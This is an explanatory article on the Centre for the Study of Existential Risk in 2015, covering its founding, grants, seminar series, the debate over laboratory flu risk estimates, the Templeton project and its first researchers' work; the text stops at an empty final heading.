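# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2015: first grants and first hires

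## What was CSER, and what did it have at the start of 2015?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a Cambridge University research centre for the study of dangers that could cause human extinction, especially those from new technology. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. At the start of 2015 it had a university address, an eminent advisory board and a manager, but no researchers.

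CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told the journalist Richard Sergay that an existential risk is a threat that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would be an example of the first kind, and a nuclear war whose survivors could never rebuild civilisation would be an example of the second. CSER's public description in the University of Cambridge's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) is narrower, covering only risks to "the existence of our entire species".

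CSER's other key term is extreme technological risk, or ETR, which means a low-probability, very high-impact risk that arises from technology. A supervolcano could be an existential risk but is not an ETR, while an engineered virus that killed a billion people would be an ETR even though humanity would very probably survive it. The Templeton World Charity Foundation began funding a project at CSER in October 2015. Its page about the project, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, says the worry is that new technologies might put catastrophic power in very few hands or, in the case of AI, take it out of human hands altogether. The foundation adds that nobody can say much about the size of these risks yet, because scientists have paid them so little attention.

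### Founding

The idea for the centre came from a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, when Price shared a cab to a conference dinner with Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had not expected to hear this from someone so successful in computing. Later, at Cambridge, he spoke to Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who was already known for worrying about humanity's future. Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at the university so that all three could meet, and at that meeting they agreed to set up a centre.

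The founders first called CSER the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. When they wrote their founding statement, available in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, a research centre was still only an aim. Price dates CSER's beginning to its website launch in June 2012, and a public announcement that November drew much attention. Tallinn's concern was AI, but Rees's influence soon broadened the list of topics to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

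Tallinn wanted a Cambridge centre to lend credibility to the argument that advanced AI would be dangerous by default. He had come to believe it after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer outside both universities and the AI industry, and found that almost no influential people would listen to it. In a talk to AI researchers, Tallinn explained that many people judge an argument by the reputation of whoever makes it, so this one needed reputable backers. He thought the centre's name, the university's standing and the people on the advisory board "pretty much took care of" that. He joked that CSER's main contribution had been a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says who?"

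CSER's board included Stephen Hawking and leading figures in AI, synthetic biology and economics. Price told the writer Sophie Hebden that the founders had deliberately chosen very well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, also reports his view that the plan was working and that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". Price was assessing a project he had helped found, and Hebden notes that the founders of the AI company DeepMind and members of IBM's Watson team had been voicing similar concerns in the same months, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to CSER.

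### Why there was no research team

Despite its reputation, the centre lacked money for salaries. In her April 2015 article, nearly three years after the website went up, Hebden wrote that the centre "isn't really there", at least as a physical place. It was a network of people worried about existential risk.

The university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted CSER and gave it logistical support, but the university had not given it a research budget. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people assume a university will give money to a centre with famous founders, but "that's not what happens". New centres of this kind have to raise their money from research councils, foundations and private donors.

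The founders had brought in Ó hÉigeartaigh in November 2012 to do that work. He came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied similar questions, and at first he kept his job there. A seed donation from Tallinn paid for part of his time and for lectures, workshops and writing grant applications. He was not due to start a six-month leave from Oxford and work on CSER full-time until April 2014, according to the notice *Cambridge (England) lecture*. Other private donors included a young man working in finance and the head of a New York investment fund. CSER described their gifts as money for events, fundraising, building a research network and outreach, with none for researchers.

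The centre's best chance of funding a team had been a bid to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research. CSER and FHI applied together in January 2013 for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid passed the first two rounds, but the council rejected it at a very late stage, around the end of 2013. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected to be hiring a full team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded. In a smaller setback, Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council rejected another application that its reviewers had ranked highly.

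Ó hÉigeartaigh explained the European result by saying that CSER had asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. This seems plausible, and it suggests a circular problem. Few scientists studied ETRs, partly because funders had no established field to put the applications in, and the lack of research made ETRs hard to assess. After the two rejections, CSER turned to foundations. By April 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough from grants and individual donors for three postdocs (researchers with doctorates on fixed-term contracts), and the first started that September, according to CSER's *About us*. That was about a year and a half later than he had hoped.

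### What CSER could do without researchers

In the meantime, the centre could bring people together. A scientific attaché of the German government approached CSER in October 2013, and CSER and the Germans held a joint meeting on existential risk in September 2014. The meeting led to two workshops, one on managing risk in biotechnology and one on research into flu transmission, which Volkswagen hosted in December 2014. CSER also helped organise a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

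The same month it began a monthly seminar series in Cambridge. Anyone could come free of charge after registering, according to CRASSH's *Risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments in potentially pandemic pathogens* (2015), the notice for the first session. Enough people were interested in that session that CSER, in *Gain of Function Influenza Research* (2015), undertook to try to record all the later ones and put them online. The university's collection of recordings includes these talks from 2015, of which Russell's and Heal's were public lectures:

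| Date | Speaker | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Marc Lipsitch, epidemiologist | Risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments in potentially pandemic pathogens |
| 20 February | Murray Shanahan, AI researcher | Minds Like Ours: An Approach to AI Risk |
| 24 April | Toby Ord, philosopher | Will We Cause Our Own Extinction? |
| 15 May | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence |
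| 19 June | Margaret Boden, cognitive scientist | Human-level AI: Is It Looming or Illusory? |
| 20 November | Jane Heal, philosopher | Pushing the Limits |

Three of the six talks were about AI. Shanahan discussed modelling an AI on the human brain, so that it would be human-like as well as human-level. According to the abstract that Nicholas Robinson, the series administrator, sent out, such a machine might be capable of empathy, but also of suffering. Chace, who was in the audience, reported in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that Russell asked what would happen if AI research reached its goal, a question he had been thinking about for over 20 years. Boden's title questioned whether human-level AI was coming at all.

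Ord's seminar was the most relevant to why CSER concentrated on technology. Ord used the long fossil record of humans and other species to argue that all natural causes together have less than a 1% chance of ending humanity in any century, and probably less than 0.1%. The abstract, in *Centre for The Study of Existential Risk Seminar Series* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), adds that no similar limit is available for risks that humans create. We can learn very little from the fossil record about machines and viruses that nobody has made before.

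### The first seminar: expected deaths from a laboratory flu

Lipsitch, of Harvard, opened the series with a case in which someone had tried to quantify an ETR. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals whose response to flu is most like humans' response. Virologists call this "gain-of-function" research because the microbe gains an ability it lacked. In October 2014 the US government had paused new funding for such experiments on flu and two other viruses, and according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* the pause lasted until December 2017.

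Lipsitch used the insurers' method of multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences. He and Inglesby had published the inputs a month before the seminar, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). To estimate the probability, they began with accident records from high-containment ("BSL3") laboratories in the United States, where staff had caught 4 infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years. A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. They then used a range of 5% to 60% for the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. To estimate the consequences, they used the share of the world's population that past flu pandemics had infected, and a death rate among the infected of between 1% and the roughly 60% seen in known human cases of H5N1.

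| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection per year (4 ÷ 2,044) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that it spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People infected, out of 7 billion | 24% | 38% |
| Share of the infected who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths if the pandemic happens | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | about 1,700 | about 1.6 million |

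Lipsitch and Inglesby gave the result as 2,000 to 1.4 million. Their article puts deaths in the mildest pandemic at "2 million", which must be a slip, because 0.01% of 2 million is 200. Their inputs give 17 million deaths, 0.01% of which is close to 2,000.

The 2,000 is an average. At the low end, 9,999 of every 10,000 laboratory-years would pass without a pandemic, and the remaining one would see a pandemic that killed 17 million people. This makes ETRs hard to manage, because a laboratory can have a spotless record for decades and still be running an unacceptable risk. Even the worst case in the table would leave more than three quarters of humanity alive, so the risk is extreme but not existential in CSER's strict sense.

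Hebden understood the figure as "at least" 2,000, but Lipsitch and Inglesby themselves noted that it might be too high, because most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. Lipsitch told Hebden that the research was still too dangerous even if the estimate was only right to within a factor of 1,000. At the low end, that would mean about two expected deaths per laboratory per year.

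Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written one of the H5N1 studies, replied that the world could not do without this research. He argued that it shows which mutations matter and how well existing vaccines would work against them. Governments need to know that, he said, before they spend millions on stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry in China to guard against a pandemic that could easily arise in nature. In Hebden's account, Smith did not dispute the arithmetic or estimate how many lives the knowledge might save, so the two men's arguments could not be compared on the same scale.

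Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that these experiments should be compared with whatever else the same money would buy, such as safer flu research or better surveillance. They also doubted that lists of dangerous mutations were of much practical use. One mutation that scientists treated as a warning sign turned up in some samples of the 2009 pandemic strain without making them deadlier or more contagious.

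A week after the seminar, Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had done some of the ferret experiments, challenged the arithmetic in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). He used the same accident records to calculate a pandemic risk of less than one in 33 billion years. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he began with a rate below one per 70,000 worker-years. He divided it by 10 for his laboratory's sealed cabinets and training, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for antiviral drugs. He then divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because treated patients would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

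Most of the gap comes from those factors, and several of them look weak. The factor of 10 was Fouchier's own assumption, and Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called it arbitrary. They pointed out that in three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control, staff had carried dangerous material out of the secure laboratory believing it was harmless, and no cabinet or quarantine rule at the first laboratory helps with that. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years also doesn't rule out a rate close to the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%.

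Their best point, to my mind the one that also bears on Smith's case, concerned the ferrets.

If the altered viruses are weaker in humans, as Fouchier suggested, the experiments are safer but a poorer guide to which natural viruses threaten people. If only one ferret-adapted strain in four were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter of the estimate, though still very high, and three out of four warnings that health officials draw from the work would be false alarms.

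A later study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in this research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That is lower than Lipsitch's estimate, which was for a single laboratory, but even the low end means one pandemic every 50,000 years, far more frequent than one every 33 billion years.

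## Who paid for CSER's research, and what was the Templeton project meant to do?

CSER's largest grant of 2015 came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), which gave $2,744,668 for a three-year project, Managing Extreme Technological Risk. The grant was worth about £1.8 million at the time, or £600,000 a year. The foundation lists it as grant TWCF 0128, with Huw Price as director and dates of 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018.

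Price had the money, or at least a firm promise of it, by May 2015. In that month's issue of the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's newsletter, *Philosophy at Cambridge*, the faculty's chair, Richard Holton, wrote that Price had "major Templeton funding" for CSER. The exact date of the award is unclear. Holton also mentioned a "large Templeton project" on the philosophy of mind, which the Cambridge philosopher Tim Crane was about to lead. Crane's money came from the John Templeton Foundation, a separate charity from CSER's funder, though the investor John Templeton founded both.

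### How the project would work

Nobody had an established method for studying ETRs as a class, so Price's team proposed to build one by trial and error. According to the project's abstract, they would start with a "preliminary model" of what studying and managing ETRs requires, put parts of it into practice, and revise the model based on what succeeded and what failed. They promised scientific papers and practical results, such as best practices for reducing the risks.

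CSER's job adverts give a fair idea of the model's components, which the abstract does not list. On 5 October 2015, four days after the grant began, *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) advertised posts for an academic project manager and three researchers, who would work on how to evaluate ETRs, on the culture of science and on responsible innovation. The project also had a horizon-scanning strand, a structured search for emerging threats, and CSER was still recruiting for it when it published *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate* (2018). Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that the project's advisers included Partha Dasgupta, Nick Bostrom and Bill Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation biologist.

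Learning from failure is harder in this field than in most, because nobody would be alive to study a failure to prevent extinction. The team could only test smaller things, such as whether a panel of experts gave useful warnings or whether a laboratory adopted a guideline. That seems a sensible way to begin, but it leaves unclear how anyone would know whether the project had fulfilled the hope at the end of its abstract, to "substantially reduce the long-term risk" of humanity destroying itself through technology.

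The project also assumed that one centre should study all these dangers together. CSER, which called this its "flagship research project", hypothesised that researchers from different disciplines, working together and with close links to technologists and policymakers, would find things that they would miss separately. A flu specialist and an AI specialist share some problems, such as having to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, even though they may not have much to teach each other about viruses or software.

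### Evaluating extreme risks

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety measure is worthwhile. They multiply the harm by its probability, as Lipsitch did for laboratory flu, and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. In *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, the advert for the evaluation post, CSER sought someone to work out, under Dasgupta's guidance, where this approach stops being reliable.

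One difficulty is that economists usually "discount" future costs and benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than 400 deaths today, so a government that applied that rate to lives would spend almost nothing to prevent the future deaths. CSER listed the theory of discounting among the subjects applicants might come from.

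Another is what CSER called "small probabilities of large payoffs". Suppose a government can either save 900 people for certain or pay for a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future people. The project is better by the usual arithmetic, because its expected benefit is 1,000 lives, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The choice also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance is one in ten billion, the expected benefit drops to 100 lives and the government should save the 900 instead. Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed by far more than a factor of ten about the risk from laboratory flu.

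Another question, from population ethics, is how much future people count. A disaster that killed everyone alive would also prevent all later generations from being born. Some philosophers regard this as an enormous further loss, which would make extinction far worse than a disaster that killed 99% of humanity. Others hold that never being born harms nobody, so the loss consists mainly of the deaths of people already alive. Comparing ETRs with other global priorities, as CSER wanted to, requires taking some position on this. Since philosophers disagree, the new researcher would also study how to make decisions while unsure which moral view is right.

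On its page about the project, CSER argued that future generations have no voice in present politics and that "it seems discriminatory to disregard their interests". This is a good argument about a nuclear war that leaves survivors, because their descendants will be worse off. It works less well for extinction, which would leave no descendants to discriminate against. To show that extinction would be worse than the deaths of the present generation alone, CSER needed a further argument about people who might never exist.

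### The culture of science

CSER hypothesised that the culture of science is "in some ways ill-adapted" to managing extreme technological risks over the long term, and that scientists might improve matters by "tweaking" how they work. The advert for this post, also titled *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, offered a place alongside Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science.

One topic was inductive risk, the risk of making a mistake when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Scientists usually want strong evidence before they announce a new effect, because false discoveries waste other people's time. But the right amount of evidence depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that precautions against an accident cost £1 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion. They are worth taking if the chance of the accident is above 0.1%, so a scientist who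 waited to be 95% sure before warning anyone would wait far too long.

The advert also mentioned the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against a serious danger without waiting for proof that it is real. CSER was interested in the principle's limits as well as its uses. The flu experiments show one limit, because continuing and stopping them both carried a danger, and the principle does not settle which one to guard against.

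CSER also wanted to examine the case for scientific pluralism and "breakout thinking", which seem to mean supporting several approaches at once, including some that most experts would dismiss. The centre's founders had themselves needed an eminent board to get Tallinn's argument about AI heard. The new researcher could ask whether science should make it easier for such arguments to get a hearing.

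Adrian Currie, who worked on this strand from 2016, later gave the hypothesis some support. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, he argued that existential risk research needs a specific kind of creativity, which the incentives in most traditional sciences do little to encourage. His argument was philosophical, and someone would still have to change the incentives to find out whether "tweaking" them helps.

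### Responsible innovation

CSER wanted a researcher to find out how to make the people who build new technologies more aware of risks and more responsible towards society, "without discouraging innovation". These people usually know the most about a technology and also have the most reason to press ahead with it. The researcher would draw on the history of how societies have governed technologies and compare different forms of regulation.

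The question is worded as if care and invention can go together. Often they can, as when a laboratory installs better safety cabinets and carries on with its experiments. But if the only safe course is not to build something at all, a policy that never discourages innovation will fail in the most dangerous cases. In his interview with Sergay, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that it would be irresponsible to talk only about the risks of technology. People may need powerful technologies to deflect an asteroid or produce cleaner energy. I think this is a good reason not to oppose new technology in general, but it isn't enough for a regulator to decide what to do about a particular experiment.

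A later case gives some idea of what CSER hoped for. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by CSER and Oxford's FHI suggested that researchers might need to assess the risks of some work before publishing it. Early in 2019, the AI company OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results. In a submission to a national assessment of research, the University of Cambridge presented this as OpenAI following CSER's recommendation, but the university had an incentive to claim credit.

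### The other grants

CSER had a separate project with a similar name, Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk. It began recruiting for this project earlier, on 22 March 2015, when it advertised for up to four postdocs (CSER, 2015). *Postdoctoral researcher*, a CSER advert from that April, described a two-year project that Price would lead and Ó hÉigeartaigh would manage.

The two projects overlapped a good deal. In the spring, CSER was looking for someone to study the ethics and evaluation of ETRs with Dasgupta, and in October it advertised a very similar post on the Templeton project. The spring post was more ambitious because it included developing a new form of cost-benefit analysis better suited to ETRs. CSER divided its research agenda into general methods and the study of specific dangers such as AI, synthetic biology and geoengineering, and placed this project mainly under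 general methods too.

It is unclear who paid for the project. CSER named no funder in the adverts, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the project at £0.8 million from "combined funding sources". Individual donors probably gave some of this, since they had provided part of the money he had raised for postdocs by April 2015.

The Isaac Newton Trust is another possible but less likely source. The trust, a Cambridge charity, often pays part of a postdoc's salary if the department finds matching money elsewhere. Its *Annual Report* does not list CSER among the research grants for July 2014 to June 2015, although the trust could have made a grant in another year.

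Ó hÉigeartaigh listed two further grants, one for environmental risks and one for AI policy. According to CSER's *1 million grant for research into long term impact*, CSER shared the AI grant with FHI, and the money came through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston organisation concerned with risks from AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave Price a much larger grant for a separate AI centre.

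| Project | Funder | Amount | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | TWCF | $2,744,668 (about £1.8 million) | October 2015 to September 2018 | A general method for managing ETRs |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | Unclear | £0.8 million | Two years, with posts from autumn 2015 | Mainly general methods, including ethics and evaluation |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | Unclear | £0.3 million | Unclear | Environmental risks |
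| Strategic Research Centre for AI Policy | FLI, with money from the Open Philanthropy Project and Elon Musk | £1 million, shared with Oxford | Awarded in 2015 | Long-term effects of AI and policy responses |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | Up to £10 million | Ten years, announced in December 2015 | A separate centre for research on AI |

Leaving aside the last two, which involved other institutions or a separate centre, TWCF supplied about three fifths of CSER's research money.

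### What the money could not buy

These grants paid for researchers but for very little of the work of running the centre. In CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh told supporters that most of the grants did not allow him to hire people for project management, communications, fundraising or administration. He thought CSER was much worse off in this respect than similar organisations. The October 2015 advert for a project manager had described a postdoctoral role that combined academic and administrative work, which may have been a way to fund some administration with research money. By the summer of 2016 the centre was preparing to recruit a project manager again, and Ó hÉigeartaigh apologised for communicating so little during an "exceptionally high-workload year".

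He wanted more money without conditions so that CSER could act quickly, for example to organise a workshop at short notice, support a promising PhD student, or put up some of its own money to improve its chances of winning a larger grant.

The grants also influenced which subjects CSER studied. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the early grants had "a heavy philosophy and social science component", partly because of the centre's leadership and the opportunities it had found. Philosophers are well placed to study discounting or what we owe to future generations, but less so to judge whether a particular virus or AI system is dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists.

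CSER advertised the three Templeton research posts as funded until 30 September 2018 "in the first instance", and hoped to fill them from January 2016. A researcher who started that month would have 33 months of funding, and Currie, who arrived in June, had 28 at most. By the summer of 2016 CSER had committed all its current grant money, and all its funding was due to end in September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore made raising money for the years after that his main long-term goal, ahead of further expansion.

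### Funding after 2018

In March 2018, six months before the Templeton grant was due to end, the Isaac Newton Trust agreed to give CSER £668,145 over five years towards salaries, according to the trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). That was about £134,000 a year, less than a quarter of what TWCF had been paying, but donors and foundations added matching funds. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes wrote in *Fundraising Success* that this money, together with other new grants and renewals, would let CSER continue and expand its research from 2019 to 2024. The Templeton project seems to have continued past its original end date, since CSER was taking applications for the horizon-scanning post until 16 September 2018, two weeks before the grant was due to end.

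The Templeton World Charity Foundation also paid for a successor to Managing Extreme Technological Risk, with Martin Rees as director. In *A Science of Global Risk*, the foundation called the earlier work a successful "pilot project". Ó hÉigeartaigh had called it "our main project", but "pilot" fairly describes work that began with a preliminary model and was supposed to revise it. The new project covered global risks in general, including pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. Its planned output included two books and a series of policy reports. CSER had recruited for three positions on it by 2020 (CSER 2020).

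## Who were the first researchers, and what did they work on?

CSER's first three researchers were Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science who came from Google; Yang Liu, a decision theorist from Columbia University; and Bonnie Wintle, an Australian specialist in expert judgement. CSER recruited them for Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk, not for the larger Templeton project. Avin started in September 2015, Liu in October, and Wintle in February 2016. CSER therefore ended 2015 with two researchers, although the April forecast was three by the summer.

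### The first recruitment round

CSER advertised its posts in March 2015, and candidates had until 24 April to apply. Ó hÉigeartaigh told supporters that the centre was moving to "full research operations" and would hire again in the autumn. Three projects were ready to start: the evaluation of ETRs with Dasgupta, horizon-scanning with Sutherland, and responsible innovation with Robert Doubleday of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Candidates could also suggest other projects. Each sent a proposal of up to 1,500 words explaining what their skills could contribute.

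One reader complained that the advert was too broad for people to know whether applying was worth the effort. Price replied that CSER had deliberately not listed the fields it wanted, because some applicants would have ideas that the centre had not thought of. He expected the postdocs to publish mainly in their own disciplines' journals and so spread interest in extreme risks there. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a practical reason as well. Some of the money for these posts came without conditions, whereas later rounds would have to fill specific jobs on specific grants.

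Ó hÉigeartaigh described the search in the comments on Sean OH and Ryan's online post *One week left for CSER researcher applications*. He had written to the leading departments in the most relevant fields and to small research centres, asking each contact to suggest others. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying forecasting, put him in touch with people who eventually led him to Wintle's centre in Australia, whose director he had never heard of. The ten best candidates came about equally from people already interested in existential risk, ordinary academic job adverts, and these specialist contacts.

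In June he called the hires "stellar" and said the panel had turned away several people he would normally have thought excellent. He believed all the hires were new to existential risk. That was good for a field trying to attract new people, but it meant nobody arrived with half-finished papers on the subject.

Only one of the three projects that were ready, horizon-scanning, got a dedicated researcher. Liu had his own subject, and Avin was still choosing between several ideas a month after he started. This is probably why CSER advertised for people to work on evaluation and responsible innovation again in October, this time with Templeton money.

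### The second round and the 2016 appointments

By October Ó hÉigeartaigh had left Oxford to run CSER full-time. The centre now paid Price to spend half his time as Academic Director, and he spent the other half as a professor in the Faculty of Philosophy. Applications for the four Templeton posts were due by 12 November. The academic project manager, a job Ó hÉigeartaigh called "our biggest bottleneck", would coordinate the research, help win grants and present the results to funders and policymakers.

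In its summer 2016 update, CSER listed its new staff by subject but did not say which post each person held. The likely matches are:

| Post advertised in October 2015 | Likely appointee | Work by summer 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of ETRs | Simon Beard | Population ethics, future generations and alternatives to cost-benefit analysis |
| Culture of science | Adrian Currie | Extreme risk and the culture of science |
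| Responsible innovation | Julius Weitzdörfer | Law, governance and catastrophic risk |
| Academic project manager | Catherine Rhodes | Biological risks, biotechnology governance and project management |

By Ó hÉigeartaigh's count, CSER grew from one researcher in September 2015 to eight in August 2016. The update names only seven postdocs already working there, so he may have included Tatsuya Amano, who was due to start work on environmental risks in September. Either way, CSER had come close to its target of nine or ten postdocs within a year.

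### Avin: classifying catastrophes

Avin led a group project on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of disasters, technological or not, that could kill a large share of humanity. Earlier researchers had mostly studied one disaster at a time, tracing how it would lead to mass deaths. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues split each disaster into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and people's failure to prevent or limit the disaster. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, the critical system would be food production, the spreading mechanism would be a dust cloud that blocks sunlight, and the failure of prevention would be the lack of technology to deflect the asteroid.

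They defined a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce "humanity's ability to survive in its current form". These systems range from the physical environment and the body's cells to ecosystems, farming, health care and electricity. Nobody can live without working cells, and farming and health care keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks.

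Most failures of such systems stay local. A regional crop failure becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads it. Dust can travel through the air, a virus can copy itself and travel by plane, and a computer worm can shut down power plants in many countries. Ideas can also spread danger, as when instructions for making a pathogen at home circulate online.

The group then made a grid of critical systems against spread mechanisms and placed eight scenarios in it, including a natural pandemic, an engineered pathogen, nuclear war and weaponised AI. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars turned out to threaten mass starvation in the same way, by darkening the sky for years. A government that considered each separately might think only of deflecting asteroids or reducing nuclear arsenals. Considering them together strengthens the case for finding ways to produce food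 without sunlight.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats* that this approach can work despite some gaps in our knowledge. A researcher can find a weakness in the food system without knowing which disaster will expose it. But the grid contains no probabilities. Suppose sunless food would help in three disasters that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening this year, and a quarantine plan would help in one pandemic with a 1-in-1,000 chance. The food would cover more of the grid, but the world would be over 30 times more likely to need the quarantine plan. Avin and his co-authors acknowledged that probability, cost and effectiveness also matter.

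They also left failures of prevention out of the grid, because including them would have split every scenario into many smaller ones. A pandemic that begins because a country neglected to monitor animal diseases calls for a different policy from one that begins in a laboratory. A laboratory outbreak might itself result from one worker's mistake, a shortage of staff or weak international monitoring. Lipsitch and Fouchier had disagreed about this kind of question, so the grid could not have settled their argument.

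Even so, CSER's researchers seem to have found the scheme useful. According to an introductory note to the reprint of *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024), it provided a framework for much of the centre's research.

### Liu: predicting your own choices

Liu worked on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. CSER wanted him to study problems relevant to advanced AI and to connect academic philosophers with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that did mathematical work on AI safety. In 2017 he and Haim Gaifman published *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, a paper on the mathematical foundations of decision theory.

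He also wrote a paper with Price about whether people can predict their own choices while they are making them. Some philosophers think that while you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, you cannot also believe there is a 70% chance you will choose Italy, because deciding what to do crowds out predicting what you will do. Alan Hájek, who took the example from his own case, thinks you can.

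Hájek objected that, on the opposing view, your credence (degree of belief) that you will go to Italy would vanish when you started deliberating and reappear when you finished. In standard Bayesian theory, people should change their credences only by a fixed rule for taking in new evidence, and the rule does not allow such gaps.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, replied that gaps like this are common and harmless. In their example, the fictional detective Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. She learned something important over lunch and is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. Calling her 75% confident would now be misleading, but she has not reached a new figure either. A satnav is in a similar state while it recalculates a route. Any real agent needs time to update its beliefs, and Liu and Price regard deliberation as a kind of updating,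 in which the agent revises its beliefs about what it will do.

Hájek also raised an objection that is harder to answer. You know more about your own mind than onlookers do, so it seems strange that they can give odds on your choice and you cannot. Liu and Price's answer relies on what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you will go to Italy, you normally answer by thinking about whether to go, rather than by examining yourself as a psychologist would. While you are still making up your mind, you have no settled answer to report.

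Your willingness to bet on your own choice is poor evidence of what you believed beforehand, because the bet changes the choice. If you stand to win £1,000 by going to Italy, you have a new reason to go. This is a problem for a critic who might reply that anyone forced to bet on their own choice would accept some odds and refuse others, and that those odds reveal a credence. Liu and Price accepted that much depends on what "credence" means. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), they argued that people who seem to disagree about this question are often just using words differently.

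The connection with AI is indirect. One of MIRI's puzzles concerns a program that can reason about its own code and must choose between $5 and $10. If the program concludes that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" counts as true in ordinary logic, because the "if" part is false. The program could use that statement to justify taking the $5. An account of what an agent can believe about its own pending choice is relevant to this puzzle, though Liu and Price did not solve it.

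### Wintle: asking experts systematically

Wintle came from Australia's Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis. She had worked on automated horizon-scanning tools with funding from a US intelligence research agency, and had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting. At CSER she led the horizon-scanning with Sutherland's group.

Her main exercise concerned biological engineering. CSER planned a workshop for November 2016, and the results came out a year later as *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. The participants collected 70 possible issues, then narrowed them over several rounds to 20 that they judged new, potentially important worldwide, and little known outside the field. In scans of this type, experts usually score the issues privately, discuss them, and then score them privately again. Private scoring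 makes it harder for a senior or talkative person to sway the others, and discussion lets specialists share what they know with the whole group.

This is a good way to decide what to look at next, but it does not measure how dangerous anything is. It also depends on who is on the panel, since the members cannot pick an issue that none of them has thought of.

Wintle also studied how to combine experts' numerical estimates. If one expert puts the chance of an accident at 10% and another at 50%, the simple average is 30%. A researcher might instead test both on questions with known answers and give more weight to the one who does better. If the first expert gets three times the weight, the combined estimate falls to 20%. This weighting is difficult to apply to existential risks because the test questions have to be about smaller or more familiar events, and an expert who does well on those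 may be no better than anyone else at judging an unprecedented disaster.

### The complaint about output

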